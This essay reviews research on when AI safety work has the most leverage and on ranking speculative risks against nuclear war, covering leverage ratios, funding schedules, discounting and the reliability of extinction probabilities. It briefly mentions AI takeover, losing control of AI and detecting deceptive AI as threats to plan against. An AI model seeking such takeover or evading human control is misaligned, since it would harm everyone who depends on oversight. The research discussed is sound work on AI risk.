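To compare two arrival dates, Cotton-Barratt multiplied three ratios:

*value of early work ÷ value of late work = (chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival) × (relevance of present work if arrival is early ÷ its relevance if late) × (total work if arrival is late ÷ total work if early)*

"Early" meant that AI of roughly human ability would arrive within 20 years of 2015, and "late" meant 20 to 70 years. The relevance ratio accounts for nearsightedness, meaning that work done now on a distant threat is more likely to be irrelevant. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses at the ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but an extra unit of work on it was worth about three times as much.

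This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he built another model with the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the work done so far then leaves the total 1% higher on the day people need the solution. Under the logarithmic curve, an extra 1% adds the same chance of success whether the total is large or small. All that matters is how much it costs to add 1%, which depends on how much work people have already done:

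*value of early work ÷ value of late work = (chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival) × (past work on late arrival ÷ past work on early arrival)*

The median guess for the ratio of past work was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so in this growth model late work is about one and a half times as valuable as early work. Cotton-Barratt thought that assuming unlimited growth was unrealistic and biased the result towards late work, and that the truth probably lay between the two models.

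| | Lowest guess | Median | Highest guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival, early ÷ late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work, late ÷ early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work, late ÷ early | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| **Value of early ÷ late work, no growth effect** | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| **Value of early ÷ late work, growth model** | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

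Using every extreme guess at once changes the answer by a factor of more than 1,000 in the model without growth and 100 in the growth model, though probably nobody held all of those extreme views. If only one input changes and the others stay at their medians, late work is better in the model without growth only at the lowest guess for total work, where the answer is 0.46. The dispute is therefore largely about how many other people will work on the problem.

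A few researchers guessed these inputs in 2015, eight for the chance of arrival and five for each of the others, and their guesses are now out of date. Someone who now thinks arrival is as likely before 2035 as in the following fifty years would replace 0.22 with 1, and the two models would then give 15 and 3, both in favour of early work. But many more people work on AI safety now than in 2015, and much of their work concerns existing systems. This raises the total effort aimed at early arrival and makes each extra unit worth less.

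Uncertainty about the total also makes an extra researcher-year more valuable. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 100 or 1,900 researcher-years. The average is 1,000, but an extra year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be 190, because it does much more good when few others have helped.

### From one extra unit to a whole budget

Cotton-Barratt's ratios give the value of one more unit of work, so they don't mean that everyone should switch to the better option. As more people move to early work, each additional unit of it is worth less.

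The same logarithmic curve gives a simple rule for the best split. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%. People can do 250 researcher-years of work now, and if arrival is late, others will do 1,000 more. A year of present work is equally useful for whichever date it targets, but doesn't help with the other. An extra researcher-year is worth 0.2 divided by the total work on early arrival, or 0.8 divided by the total work on late arrival. These values are equal when the totals are 250 and 1,000. So in this example, everyone working today should prepare for early arrival, even though it is four times less likely, and leave late arrival to the people who come later.

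If others will do only 250 more researcher-years, the best split of present work is 100 for early arrival and 150 for late. In both cases, the total of present and future effort matches the probabilities, with 20% for early arrival and 80% for late. Early arrival gets more than 20% of present effort because future effort can only go to late arrival.

### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Mia Taylor, considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It compares only their leverage, leaving aside how likely each date is.

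Taylor and MacAskill mainly add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that people with good enough values have some influence, and that those people avoid going astray in their thinking and manage to strike bargains with others. For arrival in 2035, Taylor guessed 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 0.27, compared with her result of 0.21 for 2027. MacAskill was much more pessimistic about values, but his result was also higher for 2035 (0.068) than for 2027 (0.044).

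Both expected a worse future if AI arrived in 2027, mainly because a sudden change would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They also expected a worse one in 2045, mainly because an authoritarian China would be more likely to lead. (They give Taylor's result for 2045 as 0.14, although her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. The order of the dates is the same either way.)

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30 to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 should therefore prioritize 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrives in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably could.

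MacAskill and Taylor think funders probably do not have more impact if the AI transition comes early. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, when organisations have no time to train staff. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety research while people could still control the AI. Funders' resources can also grow in the meantime. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, which would make it two to six times larger after eight more years.

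Other work to improve the future, such as preventing coups that use AI, helps only if humanity avoids an AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor think humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI arrives later, so they tentatively recommend that people doing this work plan for dates like 2045. They are unsure, though, whether such improvements would be easier or harder to make by then.

MacAskill and Taylor's reasoning is more useful than their numbers, as they say themselves. Taylor calls several of her inputs illegible guesses, and both think they could have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on another day. Their earliest date left almost two years for preparation in January 2026 but about one by December, which rules out still more projects.

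Recent grants partly support their view of funders. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). So a funder can expand quickly. But Coefficient Giving's managers describe staff time as the main limit on doing more, and they point out that organisations need time to hire and plan, so they consider money received today worth more than money received in two years, even if AI arrives late.

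*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimated how much a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken belief about when AI will arrive. A funder who was nearly certain of a medium wait for AI and learned that it would be short could do 40% more good by changing the spending schedule. The gain from the opposite correction was 20%, so with Cook's inputs, wrongly expecting AI to arrive late was the worse error.

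### Projects that take five years or more

Toby Ord, who recommends a broad distribution over arrival dates, says in *Broad Timelines* that governments, academics and the public should do more to prepare for early arrival. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on it. He suspects they undervalue projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, writing a book or changing career.

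Ord gives the example of a book that would take about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so a loss of 20% will seldom change the choice. Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety has an extra advantage because it is neglected now, and that this can matter more than the risk of being late. Taking both into account, he guesses that a project needing five to ten years would remain someone's best option about half the time.

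Toby Ord has seen long projects succeed. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He also nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared that AI might arrive too soon. Like the story of Szilard, these examples are a biased sample, because people remember the long projects that worked.

For late arrival, Ord recommends longer projects and is wary of plans that depend on today's details. By 2035 the leading companies, the main technology and the American government may all be different. He also advises people to avoid statements that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now.

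Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. If full automation of AI research is the relevant deadline, Ord's book keeps half its value instead of 80%.

Greenblatt's argument depends partly on the odds and partly on his expectation that most work aimed at early arrival will remain useful if AI arrives late, whereas work aimed at late arrival will help less if AI comes early. For example, a team that learns to detect deception in today's AI can apply much of its experience to later systems, but a programme for school pupils achieves almost nothing if the critical decisions come in two years.

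This asymmetry can change the best split a great deal. In the invented example with 250 researcher-years of work now and 250 later, the best use of present effort was 100 researcher-years for early arrival and 150 for late. If half the value of work on early arrival carried over to late arrival, and nothing carried over the other way, the best split would be 200 to 50.

Research suited to a late arrival may also help if AI arrives early. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, points out that people could hand unfinished research to AI systems once those systems can do research themselves. Even a very incomplete line of work could give the AI systems something to continue. This depends on AI becoming a useful and trustworthy researcher before it becomes dangerous, with enough time in between to do the work.

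A related argument, from Delaney's *What timelines to act on*, is that people who prepare for early arrival can change their plans if it doesn't come, while those who prepare for late arrival have no time to change theirs if the threat comes early. He makes an exception for work such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. This exception is important because the same argument for early work can be made every year, so a group that always prepares for the next three years could do so for fifteen and never begin a project that takes ten.

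### Weighting dates by leverage

In *Timelines to what?* (June 2026), Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving proposed combining probability and leverage in a single distribution. Levin starts from the dates of the decisions that will most affect how AI turns out, not from the date when AI reaches some level of ability. Important decisions may come well before or after such a milestone, and some have probably happened already.

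Levin took his starting figures from a conversation with Greenblatt, who thought 15% of the importance lay in decisions before 2029 and 40% in those after 2036. Levin then multiplied each period's share by an estimate of leverage. He set leverage at 3 for the years before 2029 and at one third for the years after 2036, because fewer people are working on the problem in the early years and it is easier to guess which companies and officials will matter. The fourth column shows the results, rescaled to add up to 100%.

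| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage | Weighted share | Share with leverage of 1.5, 1, 1 and ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 24% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 27% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% | 28% |

The leverage figures alone move the period before 2029 from least important to most important. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he warns that they may be totally wrong. If leverage varies half as much in each direction, as in the last column, the four periods deserve similar weight, with the years after 2036 slightly ahead.

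A decision can be less sensitive to estimates of leverage than the distribution behind it. Levin imagines someone who could take a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 and would then be 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which the degree would make no difference. Before any adjustment for leverage, starting work immediately scores 60 points of importance. The degree scores 63, because the student misses 15 points but gets 1.4 times the remaining 45. With Levin's leverage figures, starting work scores 87 and the degree 60. Starting work is better whenever leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it is in the next two periods, so this student doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 1.5 or 3.

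How dangerous the threat seems also affects leverage, and not always in the same direction. Delaney notes that someone who thinks AI will probably go well may believe most of the danger lies in unusually early arrival, when nobody is ready, and so should focus on that scenario. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may conclude that early arrival is almost hopeless and that effort would do more good if AI arrives late.

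Delaney found the arguments for early arrival a little stronger overall and suggested planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance of arrival. In the first section's invented timeline, that is about year 8, while the median is year 17. He calls this approach very simplistic, since in principle people should consider the effect of their work at every date, but it does give more weight to early arrival without treating the earliest dates as certain.

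### A shared portfolio

One person usually can't prepare well for several possible arrival dates. Levin's student can't spend 2027 both at university and in a government office, and someone who divides each week between a two-year plan and a twenty-year plan may do both badly. A group can assign different people to each plan.

In a 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt recommended that most projects plan for one main arrival date, because looking only for work that seems useful at any date can miss the best opportunities. For AI within ten years, he suggested helping people who already had influence. For AI in 10 to 25 years, he suggested building careers, networks and academic fields. For AI more than 60 years away, he suggested building institutions that would help later generations deal with problems nobody can yet foresee.

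He also explained why people should not all calculate probability times leverage and choose the highest result. If a thousand people do this and all move to early arrival, its leverage falls, and late arrival may become the better choice before they have all moved. People in a group can instead discuss what the whole portfolio should look like and help to fill the gaps.

Members of a group can also specialise even when they agree about the date. Suppose an engineer at an AI company and a school pupil both give early arrival a 60% chance. The engineer could do 10 units of good if AI arrives early and 6 if it arrives late, while the pupil could do 1 and 5. The engineer should prepare for early arrival, which is worth 6 units on average compared with 2.4. The pupil should prepare for late arrival, which is worth 2 compared with 0.6. Delaney gives similar advice to people in these positions,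 and says it holds even if they agree about timing.

A group can also make it easier to accept work that will probably look wasted. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt noted that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening, since the effort will probably look foolish afterwards. A funder with a hundred such projects can expect most of them to be unnecessary and still defend the whole programme.

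However, the efforts in a portfolio can undermine one another. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a campaign announcing that AI will definitely arrive in five years. If AI were 25 years away, the false alarm could make later warnings less credible. People who plan for one date therefore need to know what others are doing to prepare for other dates.

Coefficient Giving has organised part of its work as a portfolio. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across arrival dates. Nobody seems to have measured how the field as a whole divides its effort, and Delaney suggests that someone should. Ord suspects that the field leans too far towards early arrival, but says the full range of work is hard to know. Levin, whose weights put 44% on arrival before 2029, thinks the field's division may already be close to those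 weights.

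## How should a speculative threat be ranked against a known one?

A government with a fixed budget for preventing catastrophes has to divide it among threats and across years. Nuclear war could start this year with weapons that already exist. A speculative threat may never arrive, but it could be worse than nuclear war if it does. Which deserves more money depends partly on how each risk builds up over time.

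### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, which are more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk too. A step risk comes from making a change, such as introducing a new technology, and Toby Ord's name for it, transition risk, is clearer. The Trinity test, which some feared would ignite the atmosphere, posed an almost pure transition risk. Delaying the test a year would have reduced that risk only if physicists had used the year to learn something.

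Each extra year in a dangerous state adds risk, but postponing a dangerous transition does not by itself change how dangerous it is. Postponement helps if people use the time to make the transition safer, and hurts if conditions get worse in the meantime.

Postponing a technology can also prolong a state risk that the technology would have ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of starting each year and would kill a billion people on average, and that 1% of such wars would end in extinction. Suppose also that advanced AI would end the danger of nuclear war, but has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people when it arrives. Delaying AI by ten years then adds a 4.9% chance of nuclear war, or 49 million expected deaths. To save lives on balance, the delay has to cut the risk from AI from 5% to below about 4.4%. To reduce the overall chance of extinction,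 it only has to cut the risk from AI to below about 4.95%. If AI would leave the arsenals in place, delaying it adds no nuclear risk, because that risk continues either way.

Bostrom thought in 2014 that the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*. Bostrom (2026) weighs delay differently in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he considers only the interests of people now alive. Most of them will die within a century anyway, but advanced technology might save some. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk, which could favour a much longer wait.

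AI also carries both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running an existing AI system from the danger of training a stronger one. If a company slows down, it spends more months running dangerous systems and still goes through all the same training steps. If it pauses, it stops training stronger systems for a while, but the existing ones keep running. The delay is useful only if safety research makes later systems less dangerous, and nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the danger.

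In Gan's scenario, which uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If safety research is productive enough, a company can cut this to 8% by first putting all its computing power into that research and then developing AI at the usual pace. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that a society that stops permanently at a technology level with a constant hazard will eventually suffer the catastrophe. But if the danger lies in a particular experiment, the society can avoid it by never running the experiment. The danger from mirror-image bacteria can be avoided this way, because people do not need to create them to escape some other danger.

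### A worked comparison

At 0.5% a year, the same invented nuclear war has a 14% chance of happening within 30 years. A speculative threat has a 50% chance of arriving in that time and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of killing everyone.

| | Nuclear war | Speculative threat, 5% chance of killing everyone | Speculative threat, 2% chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of war or arrival | 14% | 50% | 50% |
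| Expected deaths | 140 million | 200 million | 80 million |
| Chance of extinction | 0.14% | 2.5% | 1% |

With the 5% figure, the speculative threat is worse than nuclear war in both expected deaths and likelihood of extinction. With 2%, nuclear war causes more expected deaths, but the speculative threat is still about seven times as likely to cause extinction. Nuclear war ranks higher by expected deaths when the figure is below 3.5%, and by likelihood of extinction when it is below 0.28%.

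Forecasters' estimates for both AI and nuclear war differ by large factors, so they can't settle which threat ranks higher by deaths. The ranking by extinction risk is more robust in this example, but only because of the assumption that nuclear war rarely kills everyone.

People also disagree about which measure matters. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He argued that the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all future lives. Someone who cares only about people now alive would see much less difference.

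With the example's 2% figure, nuclear war causes 60 million more expected deaths than the speculative threat, but the speculative threat is 0.86 percentage points more likely to cause extinction. The two are equally bad if losing humanity's future is as bad as about 7 billion additional deaths. Anyone who gives the future more weight than that should rank the speculative threat first.

### What effort can achieve

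Money can sometimes do more good against the smaller of two threats. Suppose that a billion dollars would remove either 2% of the nuclear risk in the table or 1% of the speculative risk at the 5% figure. The money would prevent 2.8 million expected deaths if spent on the nuclear risk, or 2 million if spent on the speculative one. Spending it on the nuclear risk would therefore save more lives, although nuclear war is the smaller threat by expected deaths. Spending it on the speculative risk would still do about nine times as much to prevent extinction.

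Neglect also matters, because extra work is usually worth more where others will do less, as it was in the choice between arrival dates. Budgets for different threats can differ enormously. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation and the Biden administration's request for $88.2 billion over five years to reduce biological risks. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers a single grant programme and the second covers a large part of a government's plans.

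People may also neglect a speculative threat because nobody knows what would help. Some precautions could make things worse. Toby Ord thinks research on deflecting asteroids may be a bad idea, since people could use the technology to send an asteroid towards Earth.

### Should later harm count for less?

Governments usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, partly because money can earn a return and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies have used annual discount rates between 2% and 7%. A benefit 30 years away counts for 41% of its full value at a 3% rate and 13% at a 7% rate.

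The choice of discount rate can change a ranking. Suppose that the nuclear war in the example would come in year 15, and the speculative catastrophe, at the 5% figure, in year 25. Discounting the later deaths by 3% a year over the ten-year gap reduces 200 million to 149 million, still more than the 140 million from nuclear war. Discounting by 7% reduces them to 102 million, so nuclear war ranks first.

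A later harm can also be discounted because people may never face it. Nuclear war could kill everyone first, but in the example the chance of this within 25 years is only about 0.1%, so it hardly affects the comparison. Even if every nuclear war prevented the technology from ever arriving, the discount would be about 12%, and the speculative threat would still cause more expected deaths. Uncertainty about whether the technology will arrive does not justify a further discount, because the 50% chance of arrival already accounts for it.

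*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a society that discounts the future more heavily gives less weight to a dangerous technology's extinction risk, but also to the growth that might justify taking that risk. Heavier discounting is therefore not always a reason to develop the technology sooner.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe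 within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a set of precautions, including better vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has three steps:

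- A 0.1-point reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average, because a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

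The weakest step is the assumed reduction in risk, which they defend as plausible but do not measure. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the risk they assume. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

Spreading the risk evenly also treats AI as a state risk, although much of its danger may come during the transition to human-level AI. Ord's 10% estimate combines a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within the century with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who accepts the 20% but thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving this decade should assign the full 10% risk to this decade.

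The result for the whole programme is little help in ranking its parts. Shulman and Thornley attribute more than 90% of the projected cost to pandemic precautions, which they argue would pay for themselves by preventing pandemics no worse than COVID-19. AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion. At the same cautious values, that spending would break even if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. That threshold is low, but nobody could tell from experience whether a programme had met it.

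Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future generations. If preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as an analysis that counted future generations. Its drawback for ranking threats is that it counts mainly deaths, so it gives little extra weight to a threat that could kill everyone. They would add projects such as refuges for rebuilding civilization if present citizens were willing to pay for them.

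### High background risk

It seems natural that preventing a catastrophe matters more in a more dangerous world. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that the opposite is often true, because people who survive one danger may soon die from another. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

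*value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and survival is worth v ÷ r, so r cancels out and the action is worth f × v. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Removing a fixed amount, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth a hundred times more if the background risk is 0.2% than if it is 20%.

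The later paper *High risk, low reward* develops the argument and finds a similar pattern if later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones. The main exception is a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 centuries.

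Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. New technologies have raised the risk so far, and future ones will be more powerful. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from hostile AI. He also thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk. But he does not address the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period.

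A commenter on the essay *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* objects that nobody has grounds to be as confident of extinction as a constant high risk implies. At 50% per century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 1 in 10 to the power of 3,000. Even a modest chance of lasting safety can account for most of the expected value of reducing risk now. If there is a 10% chance of the two-century time of perils above and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times its value if the risk is certain to stay high, but still far below the astronomical value that Thorstad questions.

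Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. In their model, this can make the risk rise and then fall even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Thorstad had criticised an earlier version for treating consumption, not technology, as the source of danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model avoids this problem. But it relies on a government that responds sensibly to risk, so Thorstad's objection that countries underinvest in safety, because most of the benefit goes to others, still applies.

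Assuming a constant risk per century makes more sense for a state risk, such as the existence of nuclear arsenals, than for a transition risk, such as the arrival of AI. If much of today's risk comes from a few transitions, people who survive them will face less danger afterwards, unless new transitions keep coming.

Thorstad's argument lowers the value of the future that extinction would destroy, not the chance of extinction from either threat in the worked comparison. This makes the ranking by deaths more important. With the 2% figure, the future had to be worth about 7 billion deaths for the speculative threat to come first. At a constant background risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect about four more centuries if it survives this one. If each holds 10 billion lives, and those lives count as much as present ones, extinction would lose 40 billion lives, so the speculative threat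 still comes first. The background risk would have to be nearly 60% per century to reverse the order.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to publicising speculative threats at all, because attention is limited. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. If such warnings draw concern away from present harms, that is a drawback to include in a ranking.

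Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

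Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third.

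Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. In every group of that experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

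This is good evidence that reading a few headlines does not make people dismiss present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, or about how governments and charities divide their money. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a funder who spends more on one risk has less to spend on the others.

Warnings of extinction may also do little to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported this view. Campaigners who fear extinction most may therefore gain more support by talking about harms people can already see.

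## What should guide the choice when no probability can be trusted?

Rankings by expected deaths need probabilities that nobody can check. Some critics conclude that governments should not use such probabilities at all, and decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without them.

### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised probabilities of extinction by AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and that a forecaster's unexplained 10% is not a justification. They look for a better basis for such probabilities in past cases, theory and personal judgement, and find none. They don't object to the forecasts as research.

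An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. People have suggested estimating the risk of extinction by AI from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

For asteroids, theory can make up for missing data. Scientists extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and they can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Researchers try to predict when AI will arrive using models that compare computers with the brain, but these models don't cover whether people would lose control of it.

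The remaining option is judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written explanations were mostly speculation that anyone could have offered.

A good track record does not help much either, because scoring rules barely detect exaggerated small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never answers below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show with Brier scores that the other forecaster is better. With the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take about a hundred million. The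 logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

This is a strong argument against treating any probability of extinction as a measurement. It is weaker against forecasts of arrival dates, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast well-defined AI milestones. They also trusted superforecasters more than AI experts, although the experts turned out to be less wrong about AI progress up to 2025. They discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high, because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That political principle does not show that the risk is low.

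*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the field of existential risk studies relies on expected value, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, in the situations where probabilities are least reliable. Ord's estimate of one in six sounds scientific to the public, but nobody knows how to check it. The calculation also requires someone to decide what each possible future is worth, which can hide a contested moral view inside a number. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks to accept. Citizens' assemblies could make the moral choices more legitimate, but their members would still need some idea of how likely each danger is.

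### Does refusing a number help?

A policymaker who rejects every estimate still has to choose a policy, even if the choice is to do nothing. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, compares this to standing at a crossing. You can refuse to bet on whether a car is coming, but you still have to cross or stay where you are. Each choice amounts to a bet, because it makes sense only if the danger is above or below some level.

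Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that a bet can be uninformed. An observer could work out probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who pointed out that a political scientist could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the answer.

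Every choice implies some belief about the danger, but that belief may have no good basis. However, a choice usually requires only a rough range. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and will bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth having even at the low end of that range. Similarly, two people who put a risk at 5% and 50% can support the same precaution if it is worth taking even when the risk is only 2%.

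### When a tiny risk rests on a long argument

Very small probabilities have a different problem, which is Bostrom's point that the analysis itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it in a formula:

*chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)*

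If the calculated risk of a disaster is tiny, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed and the disaster happens anyway can be far larger. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The flaw can be in the theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. It can also be in the model, as with the Castle Bravo bomb, or in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

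The main example is the particle collider. A safety study for the RHIC collider in the United States found that the chance of it producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the study's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

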